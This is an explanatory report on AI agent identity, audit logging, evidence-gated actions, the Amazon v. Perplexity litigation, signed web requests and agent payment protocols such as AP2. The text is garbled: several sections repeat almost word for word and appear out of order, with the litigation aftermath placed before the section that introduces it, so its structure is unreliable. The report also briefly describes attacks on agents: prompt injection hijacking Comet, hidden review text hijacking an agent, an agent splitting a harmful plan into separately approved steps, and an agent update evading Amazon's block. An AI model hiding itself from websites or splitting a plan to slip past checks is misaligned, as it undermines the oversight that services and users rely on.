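A record that proves what a user wanted also reveals it to anyone who can read the record. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) compares two things that somebody might learn about a traveller. One is that the person visited several airline websites. The other is that the person told an agent to find an affordable flight that would accommodate a medical condition and allow them to attend a job interview without their current employer finding out. An interaction record could contain every detail of that request.

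Chan and colleagues had hesitated to recommend activity logs in 2024 for a similar reason. The AUDIT design increases the risk in one respect, because more people may be able to read a transparency log than took part in the conversation. Kühlewind and Birkholz offer several remedies:

- The log would hold only a hash of the conversation, while the text stays in a store with its own access rules.
- Records would likewise refer to the data that tools return by hash. Where a record must include the data, its maker would encrypt them so that only a chosen auditor can read them.
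- When a request leaves an organisation, an opaque code would replace the list of agents that had handled it. Only that organisation could translate the code.
- Each service would see a different identifier for the same task where it has no need to match its records with those of other services, which would also make it harder to track people through their agents.

These measures reduce the exposure but don't remove it. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that even a hash alone reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time. Short messages can also be guessed. If a record can contain only "approved" or "refused", a reader can compute both hashes and see which one matches, unless the record's maker added random characters before hashing.

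Hashes also let a firm delete the text of a conversation without damaging the log, but a hash can confirm that Dana asked for an economy ticket only if somebody still has her exact words. A firm that deletes prompts after 30 days protects its users' privacy but leaves them with little evidence if a dispute starts on day 40. The draft defers the rules on retention and redaction to a later guide.

### Requiring evidence before the action

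An audit trail might get Dana her money back, but protecting a patient from the wrong drug requires a check before the drug is given. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Jakob Salfeld-Nebgen proposes that an agent should have to collect signed evidence before taking certain high-risk actions. The paper also calls this evidence "attestation", but there the word means a signed statement about a fact, such as whether a doctor's licence is valid, rather than about which software was running.

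The agent has no power to carry out such an action by itself. It goes through four steps:

1. It tells a central program, the hub, which action it wants to take. The hub returns a random identifier for this request and a list of the evidence it requires.
2. The agent asks independent sources for the evidence. Each source checks one condition and signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time.
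3. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, and then applies a fixed rule. If anything is missing, it refuses.
4. If the rule is satisfied, the hub carries out the action or gives the agent a narrow token for it. Either way, it adds its decision to a log protected by hashes.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries to release new software. The testing system must confirm that the tests passed and covered at least 80 percent of the code. The review system must confirm at least two approvals and no unresolved comments, and the security scanner must confirm that it found no serious flaws. The agent cannot forge these confirmations because it does not have the systems' keys, and it cannot reuse last week's because they contain a different identifier.

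For Dana's flight, the rule might require a signed statement of her limits from her phone and a signed fare from the airline. The hub would have blocked the €840 payment because it exceeded her €200 limit, and the agency's mistake would have delayed her by a few minutes. But someone would first have had to classify buying a ticket as a high-risk action, and all the companies involved would have had to accept the same hub. A hospital or a software company could arrange that more easily among its own systems.

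Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges three weaknesses. The hub can verify that a source signed a statement but not that the statement is true. A licence may lapse between the check and the action, so the evidence needs a short expiry time. Gathering the evidence is slow, which makes the method a poor fit for routine work.

The hub also cannot tell whether the agent's declared purpose matches what its user wants. An agent could break a harmful plan into steps that each satisfy the rule for that step. An audit trail handles that case better, because an investigator can look at all the steps together, although only afterwards. The two designs would work together fairly well. Each action the hub approves produces a signed receipt, which a later rule can require as evidence. In the paper's medical example, an agent may prescribe to a transferred patient only with a receipt showing that it has already had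 the patient's records released. An auditor could use the same receipts to reconstruct the treatment.

Salfeld-Nebgen has published a prototype and illustrates the idea with examples rather than results from real use. Organisations would still need to measure how often the evidence is wrong and how much work the checks delay.

### The IETF's response

New work at the IETF often begins with a "Birds of a Feather" (BoF) session, which the IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* describes as an initial discussion of a topic. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) requested a BoF on May 22, aiming to form a working group. Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft supported the request. Its status changed to "Declined" on July 6, and no reason is listed in the public history.

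Early readers had raised practical concerns. According to the minutes of a June 1 OAuth meeting (IETF, 2026), the design relies on about ten existing specifications and drafts. Reusing them saves work, but delays or changes in the unfinished drafts could hold up AUDIT. Sweeney (2026), an engineer commenting on the proposed charter, asked how a chain of delegation should continue through services that use cookies or API keys instead of OAuth. The outside mailing company that accepted only an API key from Dana's firm would be one such service.

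At the IETF's meeting in Vienna on July 23, participants discussed a separate proposal for a working group on agent communication protocols. The chairs asked for a show of hands on eight questions, including these:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
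| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

The results are not binding, because the IETF confirms consensus on its mailing lists. Oddly, participants backed a group "with this charter" by three to one but rejected its scope by a similar margin. Many may have wanted to form the group first and improve its scope later. One of the proposal's presenters warned against taking "correct" to mean "complete".

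The last two rows may matter more for audit records. Far more people offered to write or review documents than to build anything. A similar imbalance would badly weaken the AUDIT design, because a service that never implements the records leaves the same gap as one that refuses to keep them.

Some of the objections in Vienna apply to audit trails. According to the IETF's draft minutes, Naveed Ihsanullah argued that auditing is worthwhile only if somebody can identify who was responsible for an agent, and that credentials which expire do not identify a lasting owner. In Dana's case, record 4 names the agency's agent, but a year later she would need the name of a company that is still responsible for it. Stephen Farrell worried that the authorization information agents would pass around was very complicated and that nobody had demonstrated a safe way to handle it, and he suggested waiting for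 a working example. Speakers' names are marked as provisional in the minutes, which a co-chair compiled from human notes with the help of an AI agent.

AUDIT got a session at the next IETF meeting, in San Francisco in November 2026. The technical part of the agenda began with the difference between logging and auditing, then listed three uses, for individuals, for companies that set up cloud services, and for conversations in audio and text. The agenda also included half an hour of debate on the scope and charter, followed by questions to the room. Flanagan, writing on December 1, discusses the session as one of several at the meeting that dealt with agent identity. In early December it was still unclear whether the session would lead to a working group. The draft is still an individual submission, due to expire on March 11, 2027.

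Perplexity told the appeals court that the Assistant cannot log in by itself and needs the user to authorize purchases manually, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*.

Browsers also send websites a "user-agent string", a short text that describes the software. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to the complaint, Comet sent the same string as Google's Chrome. A different string would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it.

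Kaba also objected that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment details. EFF replied in its brief that Comet keeps the Amazon password on the user's device and never sends it to Perplexity.

Perplexity answered the demand by arguing that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. By that reasoning, if Dana may browse her account and buy a kettle, she may use software to do it. Amazon compared agents to delivery and travel intermediaries, which identify themselves to the businesses they deal with.

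Both comparisons are incomplete. A restaurant can see that a courier is not the diner, and it may decline to work with the delivery company. But nobody expects a shopper to tell a shop that she is using a screen reader or a password manager, and the Assistant also partly resembles those tools.

The law speaks of access by a person, and the Assistant is not one.

If Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers, it did not matter whether Amazon had authorized access. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the judges distinguished *Power Ventures* because the court in that case had spent most of its analysis on authorization.

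| Question | Trial court, March 2026 | Appeals court, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who accesses Amazon's computers? | Probably Perplexity | Probably the user |
| Is the user's permission enough? | Probably not | Not decided |
| Could Perplexity be liable on other grounds, such as contract or tort? | Not part of the motion | Not decided |

The entries say "probably" because both courts were judging Amazon's chances of winning, not the final outcome.

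The judges also worried that, because the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, a ruling against Perplexity "could expose users themselves to criminal liability" for helping it. Courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The judges were also unconvinced that Amazon faced irreparable harm. They thought that customers who had chosen the Assistant would blame it for a bad shopping experience, and they found the evidence of security risks limited.

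*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. The August ruling relied on an account of which computer does what, so a serious error in that account could matter a great deal.

According to Perplexity's appeal brief, Amazon had acknowledged that its Conditions of Use bind its customers and not Perplexity. Amazon might still argue that Perplexity caused customers to break those conditions, a theory the appeals court left open. Dana could then have broken her agreement with the shop without committing a crime.

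Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, on the evening of September 20 without waiting for a court to decide this. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Customers saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent was violating conditions they had agreed to. Amazon made the familiar complaints that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse could use passwords without seeing them.

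So a website can still refuse an agent it manages to detect. The ruling took away one legal weapon for when detection fails.

The index describes the agents as they were at the end of 2025.

For 21 of the 30 agents, the study found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Seven agents had published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges that a website could check. Six used user-agent strings resembling Chrome's and connected from home or local IP addresses. Only ChatGPT's agent signed its requests.

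These figures are based on developers' documentation, so some of the 21 agents may disclose more than is documented. The index also counts products rather than visits, so one popular agent could account for more traffic than 20 others, and some of the business agents may rarely visit third-party websites. The figures still make it hard to argue that identification had become normal by the end of 2025.

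Signing has spread since then, but nobody has repeated the count with the same method. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), an August briefing for managers of public services and established businesses, reports that some agents in cloud browsers now sign their traffic, while other agents act inside the user's own browser, phone or app. Muse is a newer example of an undeclared agent, if Amazon's description is right.

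## Identifying agents to websites: Amazon v. Perplexity and signed web requests

Delegation tokens and shared audit records are useful only if the agent's operator and the service agree to use them. Amazon and the AI start-up Perplexity disagreed even about whether an agent should tell a website that it is an agent.

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 because the Assistant was shopping in customers' accounts without identifying itself. The case produced the first US federal appeals court ruling on how computer-access law applies to such agents.

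### What the Assistant did in customers' accounts

Suppose Dana uses Comet at home, where she is already logged in to Amazon, and asks the Assistant to find a kettle. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which a digital rights group and four other organisations filed in support of Perplexity, explains how the parts of Comet fit together. With details from the appeals court's opinion, the process is roughly this:

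1. Comet requests a page from Amazon and displays it. With the request it sends a cookie, a string of characters that Amazon gave the browser when Dana logged in and that lets Amazon recognise her.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers work out the next step, such as opening a particular product, and send it to the Assistant.
4. The Assistant carries out the step in Dana's browser, which sends Amazon another request with the same cookie.

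Every request that reaches Amazon therefore comes from Dana's computer and carries Dana's cookie. This is impersonation, since Amazon receives no token that names the agent. According to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*, Perplexity told the appeals court that the Assistant cannot log in by itself and needs the user to authorize a purchase manually.

Browsers also send websites a "user-agent string", a short text that describes the software. Comet sent the same string as Google's Chrome, according to the complaint quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. A different string would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it.

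### Amazon's demand

Shortly before the lawsuit, Amazon's lawyer, Moez Kaba (2025), set out Amazon's version of events in *Demand to Cease and Desist*. In November 2024, Perplexity's Buy with Pro feature was ordering goods through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, which could have made returns difficult for customers. Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until the companies had agreed on terms.

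In August 2025 Amazon noticed Comet's agent in customers' accounts and asked Perplexity to identify it. Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked the agent. According to Kaba, Perplexity released a new version within 24 hours that got around the block.

Kaba gave two main reasons why Amazon needed to recognise agents. The first was the quality of shopping, because the Assistant might miss the best price and did not offer to add a product to an existing delivery. The second was security, since researchers had reported that attackers could hijack Comet with prompt injection. Kaba also objected that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment details. EFF replies in its brief that Comet keeps the Amazon password on the user's device and never sends it to Perplexity.

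Perplexity replied that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. On this view, if Dana may browse her account and buy a kettle, she may use software to do it. Amazon compared agents to delivery and travel intermediaries, which identify themselves to the businesses they deal with.

Both comparisons are incomplete. A restaurant can see that a courier is not the diner, and it may decline to work with the delivery company. But nobody expects a shopper to tell a shop that she is using a screen reader or a password manager, and the Assistant also resembles those tools in some ways.

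### Does the website also have to agree?

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal law against hacking, and on a similar California law. The part of the CFAA that Amazon invoked required it to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or beyond its authorization, and obtained information from it, and that this caused losses of at least $5,000 in a year.

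On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon's request for a preliminary injunction, which would bar the conduct while the lawsuit continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user’s permission, but without authorization by Amazon", as Courthouse News quoted the order, so a user's permission, such as Dana's, was not enough at this preliminary stage.

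The order would have barred Perplexity from using agents in the protected parts of Amazon's systems. It would also have required the company to delete the customer data its agent had collected there, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). But Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the appeals court paused the order before it took effect.

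Amazon had a precedent on its side. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court for the western states (the Ninth Circuit) held Power Ventures liable for continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had blocked it and told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had agreed to the access.

On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit nevertheless cancelled the injunction, without deciding whether a website must agree. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the court's reasoning about the word "access". The judges first asked whether Perplexity's servers communicated directly with Amazon's, and found that only the user's browser did. They then asked whether Perplexity accessed Amazon by using the Assistant as its tool. They concluded that the user accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help, since the law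 refers to access by a person and the Assistant is not a person.

Whether Amazon had authorized Perplexity to access its computers mattered only if Perplexity had accessed them. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the judges distinguished *Power Ventures* because the court in that case had mostly analyzed authorization.

| Question | Trial court, March 2026 | Appeals court, August 2026 |
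|---|---|---|
| Who accesses Amazon's computers? | Probably Perplexity | Probably the user |
| Is the user's permission enough? | Probably not | Not decided |
| Could Perplexity be liable on other grounds, such as contract or tort? | Not part of the motion | Not decided |

The entries say "probably" because both courts were judging Amazon's chances of winning, not the final outcome.

The judges also worried that a ruling against Perplexity under Amazon's theory "could expose users themselves to criminal liability" for helping it, because the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits. Courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The judges were unconvinced that Amazon faced irreparable harm. They thought customers who had chosen the Assistant would blame it rather than Amazon for a bad shopping experience, and they found the evidence of security risks limited.

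Perplexity's victory is narrow. The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and limited its holding to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon. Much depended on where the software ran. Some agents work in a browser on their provider's computers, so the provider's machine contacts the website directly. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid such connections. Companies that follow this advice will have a legal reason to favour agents in the user's own browser, which are the hardest for a website to recognise.

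### The case after the appeal

Amazon asked the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" entering their systems, according to MLex (2026). The court left the ruling in place on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The August ruling depended on a particular account of which computer does what, so a serious error in that account could matter a great deal.

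Contract law raises a separate difficulty because Amazon, as Perplexity's appeal brief notes, had acknowledged that its Conditions of Use bind its customers and not Perplexity. Amazon might argue that Perplexity caused customers to break those conditions, a theory the appeals court left open. Under that theory, Dana could have broken her agreement with the shop without committing a crime.

Without waiting for a court to settle this, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, on the evening of September 20. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Customers saw a message that an unauthorized agent was violating conditions they had agreed to. Amazon made the familiar complaints that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse could use passwords without seeing them.

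### Signing each request

Even if Perplexity had agreed to identify the Assistant in the user-agent string, the identification would have been weak, because any program can send any text. A fraudster could label a program "Comet", and Amazon could not tell. Operators can also publish the internet addresses their agents use, but addresses change, and many customers of a cloud company may share them.

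Web Bot Auth replaces the label with a signature. It applies RFC 9421, a general internet standard from 2024 for signing web requests, to automated visitors. An operator and a shop would use it like this:

1. The operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public key at a standard location on its own website.
2. When the agent is about to send a request, its software writes a short statement that includes the shop's domain, the time, an expiry time and an identifier for the key. It signs the statement with the private key.
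3. The agent sends the signature with the request, along with the location of the public key.
4. The shop fetches the public key, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature against the request.

In simplified form, the signed statement might contain:

```
site:      the shop's domain
operator:  the assistant company's domain
key:       k7
created:   14:05:00
expires:   14:06:00
purpose:   web-bot-auth
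```

If a thief changes the site or extends the expiry time, the signature no longer matches, and making a new one requires the private key. The thief could still reuse the original signature at the same shop before 14:06, so the method lets the agent add a one-time number, which the shop can refuse to accept twice.

Because the statement above does not include the product, the price or the customer, the shop can verify only that somebody with the operator's key signed a request to this site within the last minute. To verify that Dana asked for a kettle and agreed to pay €40 for it, the shop would need a delegation token or the kind of signed instruction that payment companies are developing for checkouts.

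| What the shop receives | What it can verify |
|---|---|
| A name in the user-agent string | Nothing |
| An address on an operator's published list | The request came through one of those addresses |
| A Web Bot Auth signature | Someone with the operator's key signed a request to this shop |
| The shop's own login cookie | The request came from a session logged in to this account |
| A delegation token | A server the shop trusts gave this agent a stated permission |

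The signature also doesn't show that the agent will behave well. If an attacker hijacks a properly signed agent with a hidden instruction, the agent will sign the attacker's requests too. With a signature, though, the shop knows whom to complain to and can block one operator's agents without blocking everyone else's.

The IETF formed a working group on Web Bot Auth in 2025, and engineers at Cloudflare and Google wrote the main draft. The specification was not final by the end of that year, but companies had already started to use it. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signed its requests, and Cloudflare, which screens traffic for a large share of websites, checked such signatures. Amazon's cloud business added signing to the browser it rents to companies that build agents in the same autumn that Amazon's retail business sued Perplexity.

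### How many agents identify themselves

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, Staufer, Feng and colleagues describe 30 prominent agents as they were at the end of 2025: 12 chat products with agent features, five browser agents and 13 agents for business workflows. For each agent, they filled in 45 fields from public information and invited the developer to correct the entries.

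For 21 of the 30 agents, researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Seven agents published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges that a website could check. Six used user-agent strings resembling Chrome's and connected from home or local IP addresses. Only ChatGPT's agent signed its requests.

These figures are based on what developers have documented, so some of the 21 agents may disclose more. The index also counts products rather than visits, so one popular agent could account for more traffic than 20 others, and some of the business agents may rarely visit third-party websites. Even so, it is hard to argue from these figures that identification had become normal by the end of 2025.

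Practice still varied the following summer. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers of public services and established businesses, reports that some agents in cloud browsers now sign their traffic, while others act inside the user's own browser, phone or app. Muse is a newer example of an undeclared agent, if Amazon's description of it is right.

### Agents in the user's own browser

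Websites can sometimes detect an agent in a user's browser, as Amazon did with Comet in August 2025. They can look for signs such as unusually regular clicks or pages opened faster than anybody could read them. But developers can make an agent slower and less regular, and Perplexity's update got past Amazon's block within a day, according to Amazon.

A website has little else to distinguish the agent from the customer, because the request comes from the customer's usual computer and internet connection, with the customer's cookie. Signing requests is also harder on the customer's computer than in a cloud browser. If the operator put its private key in every copy of the software, a user could extract the key and sign whatever they liked. The operator could keep the key on its own servers and sign from there, but it would then learn of every site the agent visits.

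Loosemore points out that bot detection cannot tell whether a legitimate customer asked the software to cancel a contract. That matters more than whether software is being used, and even a perfect detector would not reveal it. A thief who has Dana's password could also evade the detector by clicking every button by hand.

Loosemore therefore advises services to treat a valid login as evidence that somebody controls the account, not as proof that a person performed the action. When an agent declares itself, the service should check who runs it and what the user allowed. For important actions, the service should also apply safeguards that work whether or not an agent declares itself, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation by the user, a receipt and a way to undo the action. If Dana's bank asks her to confirm on her phone any payment above €500, it doesn't need to know whether she or an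 agent typed the amount.

The advice suits payments better than privacy. An agent that quietly reads Dana's order history spends nothing, and nobody can undo a disclosure.

### Whether identification should be compulsory

Legislators could require every agent to identify itself to the websites it visits. Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. When an agent buys the wrong thing, an operator's signature identifies a company the user can contact first.

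Security is probably Amazon's best argument, even though the appeals court found its evidence thin. Suppose researchers discover that hidden text in product reviews can hijack one company's agent. A shop that can recognise this agent can block it until the company fixes the flaw. Otherwise, the shop has to accept the risk or put obstacles in front of every customer.

Services also have to share limited capacity among their users. Loosemore cites a Dutch municipality where objections to property valuations rose by 400 percent after a commercial AI platform began filing them. People were behind those objections, but autonomous agents could cause a similar increase faster. If the agents identified themselves, the municipality could see how much of the increase came from one operator. It would have to be careful about limiting that operator, because some of the objections may be justified.

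However, a website can use the same information to shut out competitors. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reported that Amazon had added a rule against "ChatGPT-User", the agent that ChatGPT uses to fetch live information. Amazon could write this rule because OpenAI's agent identified itself by name. Comet, which presented itself as Chrome, continued to shop on Amazon.

Amazon has a commercial interest here because it offers its own shopping agent, Alexa for Shopping, which it put into its main search bar in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). EFF's brief argues that letting website owners police the tools people browse with would harm competition. An agent that compares prices across shops is useful to Dana partly because it might send her to a shop other than Amazon.

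Identification could also expose the user. A signature from a company with millions of customers reveals little about any one of them. But if Dana runs her own agent with her own key, every site she visits receives the same identifier, and the sites could combine their records of her. The easy way to avoid this is to use a large company's agent, which would strengthen the large companies. Such tracking matters more when an agent's requests reveal its user's purposes, as they did for Flanagan's traveller with the medical condition.

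Some useful work depends on websites not recognising the software that visits them. EFF's brief cites ProPublica's 2016 investigation of how Amazon's algorithm ranked products. A website that recognised an investigator's software could show it different results from those customers see.

A legal duty to identify agents would also bind honest operators more than dishonest ones. A fraudster running a romance-scam agent has no reason to sign its requests, and the unsigned agent will look more like an ordinary customer if everyone else's agents are labelled.

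On balance, the case for compulsory identification is much stronger inside a customer's account than on public pages. Amazon already knows who Dana is when she is logged in, so she loses relatively little privacy if it also learns which company's agent she uses, and an agent could do more damage inside her account. Anyone can view most of Amazon's pages without an account, and a duty to identify agents there would take away anonymity that visitors now have. Even inside accounts, the duty would need a limit on the website's power to refuse agents. The rules might let a shop turn away an agent with a known security flaw but not one that merely compares prices. A regulator would then have to judge the shop's reason for each refusal, which is difficult when a shop can describe almost any refusal as protection for its customers.

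### Proving authority without naming the user

Flanagan notes that a service can verify an agent's authority without learning who granted it. Blind signatures, a cryptographic method from the 1980s, make this possible. The IETF used them in Privacy Pass, its 2024 standards for anonymous tokens.

Suppose Dana subscribes to a newspaper and wants her agent to read articles for her without letting the newspaper keep a list of what she reads. The newspaper could give each subscriber 100 tokens a month, and the agent would use one per article. The newspaper could record which ordinary tokens it gave Dana, but blind signatures let it sign each token without seeing it, so it can't later recognize the token as hers.

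The arithmetic works with small numbers. Each result is the remainder after division by 33. The newspaper signs a number by raising it to the power 7, an exponent it keeps secret. Anybody can check the signature by raising it to the power 3, which should give back the original number.

1. Dana's agent chooses 5 as its token and 2 as a random disguise. It computes 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7, and sends 7 to the newspaper while Dana is logged in.
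2. The newspaper checks her subscription and signs: 7⁷ leaves 28.
3. The agent removes the disguise by dividing 28 by 2, and has 14.
4. Later, without logging in, the agent presents 5 and 14. The newspaper computes 14³ = 2744, which leaves 5, so the signature is genuine.

The newspaper saw 7 and 28 when Dana was logged in, and 5 and 14 when the agent read the article. Another subscriber's token could also have produced 7 with a different random disguise, so the newspaper cannot connect the two visits. It records 5 as used so that the agent cannot use it again. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, because anybody could work out the secret power from a number as small as 33.

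An issuer can express different permissions by signing with different keys, such as one for reading and another for posting comments, but each key divides the users into smaller groups. If only three subscribers may post comments, Dana's token for posting reveals that she is one of those three.

The anonymity also protects people who misuse it. If an agent copies a thousand articles with tokens from many accounts, the newspaper can limit how many tokens it issues next month but can't find out whose agent did it. A stolen token works for the thief because nothing in it refers to Dana or her agent. Such tokens therefore suit reading, searching and other actions that can do little harm. They would help less with buying the kettle, because Amazon needs a delivery address.

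## Proving that a purchase was authorised: payment protocols for agents

A shop that recognises Dana's agent still cannot tell whether she asked for a particular purchase. Online card payment systems are usually designed for customers who press "buy" themselves. If an agent pressed it and Dana later objects, the ordinary records may show only that somebody used her card details correctly.

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to give customers, shops and banks shared evidence of what the customer had approved. More than 60 firms supported the launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Version 0.2, from April 2026, also lets an agent buy something while its user is away. AP2 provides good evidence of which limits a user approved, but much weaker evidence of what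 the user wanted.

### Buying shoes with the user present

AP2's evidence consists of mandates, signed statements of what the user has authorized. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop. A payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and goes to the companies that handle the money.

The core specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires the user to approve mandates on a "trusted surface", meaning a screen that no language model controls. It also requires every check of a mandate to run in ordinary, predictable code. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* bases these requirements on the assumption that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker.

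Suppose Dana asks her agent for running shoes under $120 by Friday, and keeps her phone at hand:

1. The agent searches several shops and puts a $108 pair in a cart.
2. The shop signs a description of the cart, which commits it to those shoes at that price.
3. The agent picks a card from Dana's digital wallet and drafts the two mandates.
4. The trusted surface shows Dana the shoes, the price and the card. She approves with her fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
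5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the wallet, which checks it and issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop, which checks that the mandate matches the cart it signed.
7. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to the same cart and takes the payment. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

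With an invented hash, the mandates might contain:

```
Checkout mandate              Payment mandate
  cart:       1 pair, $108      pay to:     the shop
  cart hash:  7b2e              amount:     $108.00
                                card:       ending 4242
                                cart hash:  7b2e
```

The shared hash links the goods to the payment. If the shop raised the price to $118 after Dana approved, the new cart would have a different hash and her mandates would no longer match it. They also wouldn't match if a thief attached her payment mandate to another cart. In a dispute, an investigator can use the hash to match the mandates with the receipts, although the payment companies normally don't need to see what she bought.

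The signature may not be Dana's own, because AP2 allows the trusted surface to sign with either a credential that a third party issued to her or a key that belongs to the agent's provider. A provider's signature means only that the company vouches for her approval. That may satisfy a shop, but if Dana's dispute is with the provider, it is weak evidence and a third-party credential would be better. McConvey (2026), in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce*, reports interest in using the EU's digital identity wallets as a foundation for purchases by agents.

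### The same purchase while the user is away

If Dana is about to board a flight, she can approve "open" mandates, which contain limits instead of a finished cart:

```
Open checkout mandate
  shops:      Shop A or Shop B
  items:      one pair of model R, size 39, blue or black
Open payment mandate
  pay to:     Shop A or Shop B
  amount:     at most $119.99
  pay date:   no later than Friday
Both
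  agent key:  a7
```

On Thursday the agent finds the black pair at Shop B for $108. The shop signs the cart, and the agent signs "closed" mandates for that cart with the private key that matches a7. The agent then presents the open and closed mandates together. The wallet checks the amount, the payee and the date, while the shop checks the items. Someone who stole the open mandates could not use them without the agent's private key.

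AP2's standard limit on items is a list of acceptable product identifiers, so it cannot express Dana's request for "running shoes". The agent has to choose specific products in advance or leave the items unrestricted. A company can define a new kind of limit, but a shop that does not recognise it must refuse the mandate.

"By Friday" also changes meaning. The standard date limit controls when the payment happens, so the agent could pay on Friday for shoes that arrive the following Wednesday.

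The documentation defines the limit on a single payment as a whole number of cents, but its example uses "100.50", apparently meaning dollars. A program that followed the example could read a limit of 12000 cents as $12,000. Google or its successors can easily correct this, but until then two companies could read the same limit differently and both believe they had followed the standard.

### The wrong pair and the expensive pair

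Suppose Dana wanted road-running shoes. Her agent included a trail shoe in the list of acceptable items, and she approved the list without noticing. On Thursday the agent buys the trail shoes for $95.

Every check passes. The evidence shows that Dana approved a list with this shoe on it and that the shop sold exactly what the cart described. Neither mandate contains her original request, because the specification does not cover how the agent works out what she wants. To show that the agent misunderstood her, she would need a separate record of the conversation. If the list had contained only road shoes, the shop would have had to refuse the order.

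Now suppose the agent tries to buy a $140 pair. The wallet compares the price with the $119.99 limit and returns a signed error instead of a token, so Dana isn't charged. If the wallet skipped the check and the payment went through, the records would show a charge above the limit, and Dana could use them to show which company should have caught it. If Dana were present, she would see the $140 price on the screen, and by approving it she would raise the limit herself.

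The agent might also buy two pairs for $108 each, from different shops. Each purchase is within the limit. The specification forbids an agent from reusing an open mandate unless the earlier attempt was rejected, but the wallet and the payment companies are allowed, not required, to reject overlapping mandates. Dana's protection against paying $216 may therefore depend partly on code that her agent's provider wrote.

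### Visa, Mastercard and the OpenAI–Stripe protocol

Several other schemes began in 2025, and they prove different things. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses Web Bot Auth's signed web requests for shopping. Visa approves agents and lists their public keys, so a shop can check whether a request comes from an approved agent and whether that agent is browsing or paying. The agent can also send details that help the shop recognise its customer. The signature identifies the agent, but does not by itself prove that Dana approved these shoes.

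Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives them payment tokens that stand in for the customer's card number, so the network and the bank can see that an agent is making the payment. Mastercard and Google later developed Verifiable Intent, an AP2-compatible addition that records what the user authorized (Nawrocki, 2026, *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*).

OpenAI and Stripe designed the Agentic Commerce Protocol for purchases made inside an assistant such as ChatGPT. The user confirms the order in the assistant, which sends the shop a payment token limited to that shop, a maximum amount and a short period. The shop gets good evidence about the transaction but has to trust the assistant's provider that the user agreed to it.

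| Scheme | Which agent is it? | Did the user consent? | Is the payment tied to this purchase? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Yes, an agent Visa has approved | Not by the signature alone | Partly |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Yes, a registered agent | Yes, with Verifiable Intent | Yes, with Verifiable Intent |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Only the assistant's provider | On the provider's word | By shop, amount and time |
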